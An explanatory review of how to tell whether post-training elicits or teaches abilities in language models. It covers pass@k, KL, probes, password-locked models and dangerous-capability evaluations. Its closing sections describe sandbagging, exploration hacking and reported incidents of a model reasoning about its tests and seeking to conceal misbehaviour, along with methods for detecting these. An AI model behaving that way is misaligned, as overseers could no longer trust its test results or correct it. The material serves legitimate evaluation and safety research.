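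The team's transfer experiment doesn't settle whether reinforcement learning taught the model a new habit of composition or restored an old one. A model that had also learned the basics of Countdown, a number puzzle, solved 17% of three-number puzzles. After reinforcement learning on nested string functions, with no further Countdown training, it solved 35%, compared with about 20% after reinforcement learning on single functions. A model that had never learned the Countdown basics failed completely. Composition therefore carried over to another subject, but a restored habit would carry over just as a new one would.

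### Controlling all of pretraining

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, removed this doubt by pretraining models from scratch. (Xiang Yue is not the Yang Yue who led the pass@k study.) Each model had 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. Each problem took its arithmetic from a graph of interdependent quantities and its story from a template such as a zoo or a school. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty.

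Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The team then ran GRPO on problems from one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128. They counted a solution as correct only if every step matched the graph, so lucky guesses did not raise the score.

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, training raised accuracy at the first attempt but never raised pass@128, which is the correct result for an ability that pretraining had already supplied. On longer problems, pass@128 rose by up to 42 points when the model was trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could occasionally solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue call this range the edge of competence and report that training on easier or harder problems did not give the same consistent gains.

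Fewer slips per step probably don't explain all of the gain on long problems. A model that gets each operation right 70% of the time would solve a 10-operation problem within 128 attempts 97% of the time, a 15-operation problem 46% of the time and a 20-operation problem 10% of the time. The pretrained model's pass@128 was close to perfect on the problems it had trained on and close to zero from 15 operations upward. A constant error rate would produce a more gradual fall, so the model probably had a real limit just past its training range, and reinforcement learning moved it.

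Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar dependence on difficulty. A model that had learned only to work backward solved 38.9% of long problems suited to this method. Reinforcement learning on short problems lowered this to 25.6%, while reinforcement learning on long ones raised it to 96.0%.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested how much pretraining an ability needs before reinforcement learning can build on it. During pretraining, the model saw problems of every length in one setting but only two-operation problems in another. When the second setting made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to extend longer reasoning to that setting. At 1%, it succeeded even on problems with 20 operations. The team calls 1% sparse exposure, but it is sparse only as a proportion, since 1% of 10 billion tokens is 100 million. A failed run is also weak evidence that a model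 knows nothing, because the model trained at 0.1% had still seen about 10 million tokens of the simple problems.

Another of their experiments tested mid-training, an extra round of pretraining on data close to the later reinforcement learning problems. With the same computing budget, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by up to 10.8 points on the hardest problems. Developers often publish a "base" model that has already had mid-training. A tester who compares only that model with its final version will credit the mid-training gains to pretraining.

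### New procedures in a known grammar

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) provide the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can add a procedure, in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a model on chains of symbol replacements, with one replacement per step, then rewarded it only for a correct final answer. Because they knew the pretraining distribution and the rules, they could check every step the model wrote. After reinforcement learning, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

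The model's solutions showed how this happened. Training first made the single replacements more reliable. The model then began to merge several replacements into one valid step, either by collapsing a sequence or by doing independent replacements at once, and it reused these steps on other problems. As it had for Yuan and colleagues, fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions helped early and then stalled, because it produced many invalid shortcuts. Merged steps appeared only if pretraining had organized the single replacements into longer procedures.

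### When composition does not appear

Other studies found that reinforcement learning did not produce composition. In Krishnamurthy and colleagues' modular arithmetic experiments, models that had seen demonstrations chaining two small problems learned through reinforcement learning to chain three to five. Models that had learned to solve the separate problems but had seen no chains did not improve when reinforcement learning trained them on the longer chains. The team notes that this is in tension with the result on nested string functions.

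Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement learning with two nested functions, which their starting model could sometimes solve given many attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with three to five parts, so their model, which had never chained two parts, may never have sampled a correct answer to reinforce. Their model was also much smaller, they used far fewer training problems, and they kept a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Training on two-part chains without prior demonstrations would show whether the starting point explains the difference in results.

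The evidence also suggests that practicing skills separately is not enough for models to learn to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of math skills in isolation. The models often exceeded 69% on each skill but almost always failed on problems that needed both. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of combined problems in training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) similarly reports that training on separate skills may not transfer to combined tasks, although training on combined tasks does transfer to the separate skills.

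Models must already have the separate skills, however. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) used invented biographies to test whether models can combine facts stored in their weights with new facts in the prompt. Models fine-tuned directly on the combined task reached 90% on familiar facts and reasoning paths but 18% on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed this gap only in models that had first mastered each skill separately.

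An average score can also hide which combinations a model has learned. Park, Kaur and Arora sorted Countdown solutions by the shape of the expression and found that models mastered shallow, balanced expressions before deep, lopsided ones, and stayed unreliable on some of the lopsided ones. A single pass@k curve for all Countdown puzzles would combine results from mastered and unmastered shapes.

### Abilities that prompts do not reveal

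A model can also have an ability that doesn't appear in its ordinary output. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, showed this in small image generators. They trained a model on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for a small blue one, which it had never seen. Partway through training, the model failed when they prompted it but drew the right picture when they adjusted its internal activity. Ordinary prompts worked only later, so a test that relied on them would have dated the ability too late.

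In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities in language models. They fine-tuned a capable 7-billion-parameter coding model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a far weaker model, Pythia-1B, when it did not. They did the same for competition math, explaining faults in code, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. Then they tried to recover the abilities without the password. Each model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

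#### Recovery with demonstrations

On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. On the critique task, a few demonstrations greatly improved the score, but it never reached the level the model achieved with the password, probably because the model could not imitate the reference critiques closely.

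Counting examples therefore makes the MMLU ability look hundreds of times harder to elicit than the coding ability, although the same kind of lock hid both. Counting bits removes most of the difference. A 300-token code solution carries around 300 bits, at the rate of about 1 bit per token that Schulman and colleagues give. Three hundred answers to four-option questions carry about 600 bits if the model starts out guessing. Neither amount is enough to teach a model programming or a school curriculum.

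Fine-tuning on one subject usually also restored the model's ability in the others. This held even when each subject had its own password, although these locks were weaker. The amount of recovery varied between subjects on MMLU. Recovery across subjects is strong evidence of elicitation, because a model can't learn the answers to history questions from biology questions.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, raised the locked models above Llama's own score but often left them far below their score with the password, however many the team used. An evaluator whose demonstrations are worse than the model's hidden ability can therefore underestimate it badly. Demonstrations from a stronger model can damage other abilities. De la Fuente and Conmy found that Qwen3.5-4B did worse on GPQA, a set of hard science questions,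 after training on responses that GPT-4.1 had rewritten than after training on its own rewrites. Testers should therefore check for such damage.

#### Recovery with rewards alone

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to recover the abilities without good demonstrations, using only a signal for whether an answer was correct. In their simplest method, they had the model write 640 solutions, fine-tuned it on the best 64, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the performance on code and critiques if the weak answers were good enough to begin with. It did much worse on math, because a model imitating Pythia-1B almost never produced a correct solution. When the team locked a model into emitting random tokens, training recovered nothing.

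A pass@k test would presumably fail in the same cases, because it also needs a correct answer among the samples. A locked model might fail a math problem in all 1,000 attempts without the password and solve it on the first attempt with it. If the model then solved the problem without the password after further training, pass@k would wrongly count the solution as newly learned.

#### How strong the lock is

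The small amount of training needed to unlock a model may depend as much on the lock as on the ability. As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on more answers from the weak model, which should have taught them nothing, and accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Almost any further fine-tuning may weaken such a lock. De la Fuente and Conmy found a similar effect with a different behavior: later harmless fine-tuning erased a trained disposition but left the model's capabilities intact.

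Greenblatt and colleagues tested whether a lock is harder to remove if a model has it from the start of training. They trained tiny models of 18 million parameters this way. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data as unlocking models that had learned the lock by fine-tuning, but the amount was still small.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduces a stronger lock based on circuit-breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen inputs. It compares prompting, steering (pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction) and fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the true ability of both the ordinary locked models and the new ones, while steering failed. On code, only fine-tuning recovered what the new models could do, so a tester who had tried only prompting and steering would have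 concluded that they couldn't write code. Combining methods appeared to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever an evaluator has the access for it.

### How the measures performed

The table compares what each measure indicated with what the researchers knew about the model. Nobody reported pass@k for the password-locked models, so those entries are inferred from the reinforcement learning results. The bit counts for the locked models are the estimates above. The last row is the control in which Donoway and colleagues taught a skill before measuring EDL.

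| Model and task | Known state before training | Pass@k | Elicitation cost | Information | Was it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems, 2–10 operations (Zhang, Neubig and Yue) | Present | No gain at 128 attempts: elicited | Not measured | Not measured | Yes |
| Word problems, 15–20 operations (Zhang, Neubig and Yue) | Absent from pretraining | Clear gain at 128 attempts: taught | Not measured | Not measured | Yes |
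| Five nested functions (Yuan and colleagues) | Functions present, nesting untrained | Lead grew with attempts: taught | Not measured | Up to 800,000 bits of reward per pass: no verdict | Yes, if the model could not already nest |
| Symbol replacement (Abdulsalam and colleagues) | Only single replacements trained | Pretrained model rarely succeeded: taught | Not measured | Not measured | Yes |
| Locked code (Greenblatt and colleagues) | Hidden | Some correct attempts: elicited | Often one example: elicited | About 300 bits: elicited | Yes |
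| Locked math (Greenblatt and colleagues) | Hidden | Almost no correct attempts: taught | Often one example: elicited | A few hundred bits: elicited | Pass@k wrong, the others right |
| Locked MMLU (Greenblatt and colleagues) | Hidden | Guessing succeeds: no verdict | A few hundred examples: unclear | About 600 bits: elicited | Only the bit count |
| Skill taught in advance (Donoway and colleagues) | Present | Not measured | Not measured | EDL showed the pattern of elicitation | Yes |

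The only clear error in the table is that pass@k missed a hidden ability. The results showing that little training was needed are all correct, but they come only from models that already had the ability, so they can't show how often such a result would wrongly suggest that a model had it. Testing that would require a model known to lack the skill and a training set small enough that a tester might call the skill elicited, as with the news questions in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment. The table also has no case in which researchers ran all three measures on the same model.

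### How far toy results carry to large models

Some of the results on composition do appear in larger models. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their central result with Qwen3-4B on the simplification of logic circuits. After GRPO, the model reached valid compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024. It also used its merged steps with new variables and on one type of problem that training had never required. *Composition-RL* found gains on chains of three problems at every size it tried:

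| Model size | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Training on chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the models without this training would have caught up with more attempts. Only the developers know what data these models were pretrained on. The results show that the same training helps large models, but they can't confirm that the gain comes from new learning.

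A 100-million-parameter model trained only on word problems also has no training at all in many subjects, whereas a commercial model pretrained on trillions of words has had at least a little in most subjects. Reinforcement learning on the commercial model is therefore more likely to find some correct attempts to work with, and less likely to be the only source of a skill. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the separate skills in natural tasks are harder to tell apart than 25 named functions.

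Password locks also differ from natural concealment, and Greenblatt and colleagues list three reasons they may be too easy to open. A lock is a simple rule, whereas a model might hide an ability for more complicated reasons. The weak answers still imitated good ones, which gave reinforcement learning something to improve, but a real model might never attempt the task. The team had also just trained the models to be good at these tasks, so the ability may have been easier to elicit than one that a model picked up incidentally in pretraining.

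A method's failures in toy models therefore generalize better than the thresholds measured in them. Since sampling can miss an ability in a locked model of 7 billion parameters, it can miss one in a larger model, and the same holds for prompting and steering. But there is no reason to expect that one demonstration, 1% of the pretraining data or 128 attempts will also separate elicitation from new learning in other models. A tester can reduce this problem by running the checks on a copy of the model being studied. The tester locks a skill that the model certainly has, invents a skill of similar difficulty that it certainly lacks, and measures both before measuring the disputed one. If the procedure can't distinguish the two known skills, its result on the disputed one is weak evidence.

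## Reading the measures together when they disagree

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) asked three instruction-tuned models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or whom somebody married, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 56% of the questions, every answer was wrong. The team then added the correct answer to the sampled ones and scored them all with a probe trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. For 9% of the questions, the correct answer scored highest even though it had not appeared in any of the model's 1,000 samples.

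The models seem to know these facts when probed but not when sampled. These results are compatible because sampling measures what a model writes, while a probe measures what someone can read from its activations, in this case with the right answer already supplied. Many mistaken claims about post-training come from using one measure to answer a question that requires a different one.

### Low pass@1 and high pass@k

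A low score at the first attempt doesn't show that an ability is absent. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed only half a kilobyte to bring out grade-school math in a model that did poorly at it unaided. Even 1,000 failures may not show absence, as with the facts in *Inside-Out*. If later training made the models state those facts, the facts would count as taught under pass@1,000, while the probe results would suggest that training had elicited them.

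The opposite mistake is to treat a high pass@k as proof of a skill, since pass@k checks only the final answer. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026), a study of language models that can fill in their tokens in any order, says a high pass@k indicates that the correct reasoning lies within what the model samples. However, *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. The model solved every problem when given 8,192 attempts, but random guessing among those 30 values would do just as well, and would solve about 99% of the problems in 128 attempts.

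Dragoi and colleagues propose a second measure, Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of a model's answers are correct. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of it:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

Pass@256 puts more than 92% of its weight on values of τ below 1%, so it hardly distinguishes a model that solves a problem 3% of the time by luck from one that solves it 60% of the time by reasoning. Cover@5% separates them, because a random guesser with 30 options is right only 3.3% of the time and scores zero.

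To separate elicitation from teaching, we should set τ just above the success rate of guessing, because a higher threshold also measures reliability. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts can produce the solution, but it fails Cover@20% on that problem. Dragoi and colleagues report results at thresholds of 20% and 80%. On harder versions of five math tasks, the starting model covered 14.9% of problems at 20% and 1.1% at 80%, while the best trained version covered 33.6% and 23.3%. Training made the model more reliable, which elicitation would also do.

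### Small and large KL

The size of the KL doesn't show how much training affected a model's performance or whether it added a new ability. In Huan and colleagues' experiment, reinforcement learning produced a small KL per token but greatly improved the model's math, while fine-tuning on answers produced a much larger KL and made the model worse at following instructions.

A penalty on KL doesn't guarantee that a rising reward reflects an improvement either. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are common enough, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward under the penalty and be no more useful than the reference model. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which they prove a more reassuring result. Still, anyone who claims that training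 elicited an ability should measure the ability itself.

### Few examples and sparse changes

An ability that appears after training on a few examples wasn't necessarily latent, since Raghavendra and colleagues needed only 100 examples to teach Llama 3 8B news from after its pretraining.

A change that affects few tokens can still matter, although people tend to call such changes superficial. In *Sparse but Critical*, replacing a few dozen tokens per solution accounted for one model's whole gain in accuracy. Someone reading a list of the affected words might conclude that training had adjusted the style, because the positions where it changed the probabilities a lot often held common function words and words that introduce a step of reasoning, while numerals and operators mostly stayed as they were. But the effect depended on where in the argument the model chose a word. "The" was among the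 most frequent words at the changed positions, yet the base and trained models agreed at most places where it occurred. In one of the two trained models, the changes overrode confident predictions of the base model as well as close calls.

### Good probes

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets, but between 0 and 43% accurate on harmful requests from two other datasets.

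A result near zero is much worse than guessing, so the probes must have learned something that pointed the wrong way. The lowest scores came from probes that had learned harm from a set of forbidden questions and harmlessness from Alpaca, a set of instructions. They then classified nearly all of AdvBench, which consists of harmful instructions, as harmless. Probably they had learned to tell questions from instructions. Further experiments support this kind of explanation:

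- A classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84 to 100% on the original task.
- When GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones in the same form ("How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread"), the probes still classified most of them as harmful.
- When GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions, accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100%.

Zhao and colleagues' work suggests that the models may still represent harm. A probe uses whichever cue separates its training examples most easily, and in these datasets that cue was phrasing.

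Even a probe that detects the right concept doesn't show that the model is competent. In *Inside-Out*, using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's single most likely answer. This could not help with facts the model never wrote, because a probe can only choose among the answers it is given. When the correct answer was added to the lists for those facts, it was the only candidate the model had not written itself, so the probe may have favored it partly for a reason other than its correctness.

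### A worked case: learning to say "I don't know"

The numbers in this example are made up. A developer fine-tunes a base model on 50 examples in which the assistant admits that it doesn't know an answer. A tester collects 1,000 questions on the same subjects, keeping only those that the base model gets wrong in all of 20 attempts. The base model admits ignorance in 0.2% of its replies to these questions, or in 6% if the prompt includes a few worked examples. The fine-tuned model admits ignorance in 85%. The KL divergence between the two models on these questions is 40 nats per reply. A probe on the base model separates questions it can answer from questions it can't with 72% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

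| Reading | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Base model: 0.2%, or 6% with worked examples | The base model could already write an admission | Whether it does so on the right questions |
| Trained model: 85% | Training changed the tendency enormously | Whether the model now also declines questions it can answer |
| 50 examples | They can't list everything the model doesn't know | Whether they taught a short rule, such as declining questions about obscure people |
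| 40 nats of KL | The replies changed in other ways too | What those other changes are |
| Probe: 72% | Something in the activations goes with knowing the answer | Whether that is knowledge or the look of the question, and whether the trained model uses it |

Pass@k is of little use for measuring whether a model can recognize what it doesn't know. "I don't know" is the right reply only when the model lacks the answer, so sampling one question many times can't test the skill. A model that said "I don't know" at random in 6% of replies would say it at least once in 50 attempts on about 95% of questions, including those it could answer.

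#### Where the 40 nats went

Raising the rate from 0.2% to 85% requires

0.85 · ln(0.85/0.002) + 0.15 · ln(0.15/0.998) ≈ 4.9 nats

For a question on which the two models have exactly these rates, the total KL splits into three parts:

KL = 4.9 + 0.85 · A + 0.15 · B

A is the KL between the two models when both admit ignorance, and B is the KL when neither does. The tester can estimate both by sorting the trained model's replies by whether they admit ignorance and averaging the log-ratios in each group. If the replies that don't admit ignorance are unchanged (B = 0), A must be about 41 nats. That could happen if the trained model always admitted ignorance with the same 14-token sentence, and the base model, when admitting ignorance, gave each of those tokens a probability of 5%. Fifty examples with the same wording could easily teach such a sentence, and it would be harmless. If instead the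 admissions are worded as before (A = 0), B must be about 234 nats. In that case training has drastically changed the replies that don't admit ignorance, and the tester should read them.

#### Does the admission follow real ignorance?

The 85% doesn't cover questions the model can answer, so the tester adds 1,000 of them and computes d′, counting an admission on an unknown question as a hit and an admission on a known one as a false alarm. The table shows two possible results.

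| Model | Admits ignorance on unknown questions | Admits ignorance on known questions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, a few worked examples | 6% | 1% | 0.8 |
| Trained, outcome A | 85% | 60% | 0.8 |
| Trained, outcome B | 85% | 10% | 2.3 |

In outcome A, the trained model is no better than the base model at telling which questions it can answer. Training only made it more likely to decline, and it now declines most of the questions it could have answered, which will annoy users. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that this kind of fine-tuning can make models overly conservative.

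In outcome B, the trained model discriminates much better than the base model did with a few examples in its prompt. It also does better than the probe, whose 72% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2 if it errs equally often in both directions. Training may have taught the model something new, or the prompt and the probe may have understated what the base model could already do. The tester can check the prompt by putting all 50 examples into it and measuring the base model's d′ again.

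Outcome B could still come from a rule about how the questions look, because the test covers the same subjects as the training. Published results don't make clear what to expect on new subjects. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions, and the model also improved on two benchmarks not used in training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that this behavior transfers poorly across subjects when taught by instruction tuning, and that further fine-tuning can erode it. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for this behavior, models ranged from near-perfect on one dataset to near zero on another. Post-training generally helped, except on questions that lacked necessary information, and the reinforcement learning stage made the behavior worse.

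A test of whether a model recognizes gaps in its own knowledge also needs the right kind of question. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) sorts the questions in AbstentionBench by six reasons they can't be answered: information is missing, nobody knows the answer, the premise is false, the answer is a matter of opinion, the question is ambiguous, or the answer has changed since training. A careful reader could recognize most of these from the question and some general knowledge, so a model can score well without recognizing its own gaps. *PhantomBench* (2026) uses questions about concepts that don't exist, and reports that a model's behavior on them reliably predicts its behavior on rare real ones. But a model that declined every question would do very well on this benchmark, so the test also has to include real questions that the model can answer.

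The best question set for this case would cover subjects absent from the 50 examples and pair questions that look alike, one that the model gets right and one that it gets wrong. For example, a pair could ask for the birth years of two equally minor footballers. If d′ stays near 2.3, the look of the questions probably doesn't explain it. If d′ falls close to zero, the examples taught a rule about their own subjects.

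A stronger test is to change what the model knows while keeping the questions the same. The tester takes 200 questions that the trained model declines, writes short passages that state the answers to 100 of them, and fine-tunes the model on the passages without showing it any questions. If the model then answers those 100 and still declines the rest, its admissions of ignorance depend on what it knows. If it declines all 200, the tester should force it to answer to check whether it learned the new facts. If it did, its admissions probably depend on how the question looks. The other 100 questions are a control, because the extra fine-tuning might make the model less likely to decline any question.

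### From readings to a verdict

Li and Liu sort the gains from post-training into four regimes. In the first two, the reference model already produces the behavior, either routinely or so rarely that it appears only across many samples, and they call the gain elicitation. In the third, the behavior requires a series of improbable steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes, so training needs search, tools or feedback on the steps to reach it. They count this as creation. In the fourth, the model can't produce the behavior without new information. They present the regimes as a way to diagnose a gain and don't tie them to any one measure. The table below links the measures' readings to verdicts. The control is a skill of similar difficulty that the model certainly lacks.

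| Reference model with many samples and good prompts | Smallest training that works | Cases that the training did not cover | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds more often than guessing would | Any | Any | Elicited |
| Fails | Far less than the control needs | Succeeds | Elicited, though sampling missed it |
| Fails | Far less than the control needs | Fails | Taught: a short fact or rule that the examples contained |
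| Fails | About as much as the control needs | Either | Taught |
| Performs each part but not the whole | More than the parts need | Succeeds on new combinations | Mixed: the parts elicited, the combination taught |
| Succeeds no more often than guessing would | Not measured | Not measured | Undetermined |
| Fails, but a probe finds the concept | Not measured | Not measured | Undetermined |

The table has no column for KL because KL rarely changes the verdict. It can occasionally prove elicitation. For example, if the trained model shows a behavior in 90% of replies and the KL is only 1 nat per reply, the reference model must already have shown it in at least 23% of its replies. But a handful of samples from the reference model would also reveal that. KL is more useful for showing that something besides the behavior changed.

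Different parts of a single behavior can also need different verdicts. In the worked case, training elicited the wording of the admission, regardless of the other test results. The judgment about when to use that wording could have been elicited or taught, or it could be absent.

### What a report should state

A reader can check a verdict only if the tester reports how they reached it. The report should give:

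- the exact checkpoint of the reference model, and any mid-training or earlier post-training it had
- whether the claim concerns an ability or a tendency, and how the tester scored it
- the budget: attempts, worked examples, training data, and access to the weights
- the prompt, temperature, top-p and token limit for each model
- the success rate that guessing would achieve, and any check of the reasoning behind correct answers
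- which problems the model gained and lost, with a second batch of samples from the reference model as a control
- the direction of the KL, whether it is per token or per reply, the prompts behind it, and the average reply length
- the smallest training that worked, several points on the curve, and the same curve for a control
- for a probe, its accuracy on new topics and that of a word-count classifier
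- results on cases that the training did not cover
- any measures that disagreed, and the result that would have changed the verdict

For the worked case, with a few more made-up results, the summary might read: "On questions the base model could not answer, fine-tuning on 50 examples raised admissions of ignorance from 0.2% to 85%. The trained model also declined 10% of the questions it could answer. On new subjects its d′ was 2.2, compared with 1.9 for the base model with the same 50 examples in its prompt. One fixed sentence accounts for most of the 40 nats of KL. We conclude that training elicited both the wording and most of the judgment, and made admitting ignorance the default. If the prompted base model's d′ had been below 1, we would have concluded that training taught much of the judgment."

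## Judging the claim that a model cannot do something dangerous

Before releasing a powerful model, developers test whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. If the model fails the tests, they often say it can't do these things, although they have observed only that it didn't do them when tested. How well this observation supports the claim depends on whether the ability is latent or absent.

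Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability using very little data and computing, so a tester has to look for such methods. If the model would have to learn the ability, they expect the barrier to be higher and more predictable, because someone has to supply the missing information.

In the invented example below, a test stands in for a dangerous task, and the developer considers a score of 50% dangerous.

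| What the tester did | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted the model | 8% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned it on 30 examples | 55% | 9% |
| Fine-tuned it on 300 examples | 61% | 14% |
| Fine-tuned it on 3,000 examples | 63% | 31% |

A tester who only prompted the models would call both safe. Model A passes the threshold after 30 examples, so the claim that it can't do the task is false for anyone who can fine-tune it. Model B is still well below the threshold after 3,000 examples. If an expert needs an hour to write each example, writing 3,000 takes about a year and a half of full-time work, and an attacker with that much expert help may not need the model.

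The verdict on model B could still be wrong. The model may lack only a few short facts that the examples happened not to contain, and an attacker could supply those as easily as Raghavendra and colleagues supplied 100 news items. The amount of missing information is also a poor guide to how hard it is to obtain, since a long manual that anyone can download contains far more bits than a short trade secret. Another team might also find an easier method. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats test results as lower bounds on what a model can do. It argues that a verdict on misuse requires evaluators who are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses.

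### When elicitation puts a ceiling on risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains when failed attempts to get a model to do something dangerous support an upper limit on the harm it could cause. Developers choose a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into a company's code each month. They then build a similar but safer test, push the model's performance on it as high as they can, and extrapolate to real use. The result is an upper limit only if the people or models doing the pushing are at least as capable as the adversary they stand in for.

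When the adversary is a person, this is a comparison of labor and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches any lone terrorist, but not the whole field of machine learning research. The ceiling therefore holds only for today's methods, and Redwood Research recommends repeating the test as methods improve.

The number of attempts matters too. Testers who see no success in 1,000 attempts can't rule out a success rate of 0.3%, which would give an attacker about 30 successes in 10,000 attempts. To benefit, the attacker would have to tell which attempts succeeded, and that is hard for many dangerous tasks.

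The model itself can also be the adversary, if it deliberately does badly on a test and performs well later. Researchers call this sandbagging, and Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models imitate it. The post compares two methods of ruling it out.

#### Prompting a helpful-only model

A helpful-only model is a version trained to follow instructions, including those the released model would refuse. It is convenient because developers can use the same version for many tests. To justify relying on it, they first list the reasons a model might underperform. Helpful-only training should remove any behavior that also appears during that training. For example, a reluctance to cause harm should disappear if the training includes some dangerous requests. Sandbagging could survive, because a model might hold back only on the few tests that matter most.

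Prompting is therefore enough only if there is separate evidence that the model isn't sandbagging. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model can work out how to sandbag, whether its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and whether it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models usually do. In the same post, Redwood Research judged that models at the time could not sandbag selectively.

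That judgment is harder to rely on now. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. Neither fact proves that the model sandbagged. Trends are also hard to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi worries about sandbagging, noting that a newer OpenAI model did slightly worse on some biological tests, but a slight drop could also be noise.

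#### Fine-tuning on the task itself

The alternative is to fine-tune the model on some tasks similar to the dangerous one and test it on others. This can both detect and remove sandbagging, but only if a model that would hold back on the test tasks also holds back on the training tasks, the training signal penalizes holding back, and training then stops the model from doing it.

The first condition fails easily when there are few tasks. In the post's example, a developer splits ten dangerous tasks into five for training and five for testing. If colluding with other AI systems is one of the test tasks, and the model holds back only on that one, then the training doesn't include any task on which the model holds back.

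If the training tasks closely resemble the test tasks, fine-tuning may teach the skill, and the score then overstates what the model could have done by itself. This matters less when the adversary is a person who can fine-tune the model, because they benefit as much from a taught skill as from an elicited one. But a model acting on its own has only the abilities it already has, so in that case the tester needs to know whether fine-tuning taught the skill or elicited it. The measures from earlier sections help with this. If the model needed far less training than it did for a control skill of similar difficulty, fine-tuning probably elicited the skill.

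The training signal can be too weak if the model is better than the people who demonstrate the task or grade the answers. A model may also work best with methods that people don't use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants, so training them to imitate people could make them worse. In related experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, demonstrations from a weak model failed to recover a locked model's full ability.

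Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but a model could defeat it by never trying the approaches that work, which leaves nothing to reward. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Redwood Research thinks overseers can often counter it by proposing an approach and checking that the model carries it out competently.

According to the post, sandbagging should disappear after few examples once training does penalize it, because "stop holding back" is a simple rule that takes few bits to specify. Developers can test this prediction on models they built to underperform, but only for abilities they had already observed.

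### What frameworks and system cards say about elicitation

Many AI companies publish a safety framework describing how they will test for severe risks and what they will do if they find them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve of these frameworks and finds that seven commit the company to eliciting a model's full capabilities.

These frameworks differ on what the results mean. Amazon says its tests determine the "outer bounds" of a model's critical capabilities. OpenAI calls any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because methods keep improving. OpenAI's wording fits the evidence better, since a failed search may have missed a capability. Its framework also matches the elicitation effort to the access an attacker would have, with fine-tuning as the example for models whose weights OpenAI plans to release. The European Union's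 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation that minimizes both under-elicitation and deception by the model.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report published alongside the model in July 2026, gives two results on influence operations. A helpful-only version of the model was well below the capability needed to run one autonomously, and the fully trained model refused to help with one. Reporting both results separates ability from tendency. Refusals don't explain the helpful-only version's low score, but fine-tuning on the task might have raised it.

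Anthropic has also looked for signs of sandbagging. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company sampled 1,000 transcripts from dangerous-capability tests of that model, including some from a helpful-only version, and had another model grade them for refusals, deliberate errors and low effort. This check can detect sandbagging only if it leaves a trace in the text. Anthropic considered it unlikely that the model would sandbag without ever mentioning it, but thezvi doubts that this will remain true of later models.

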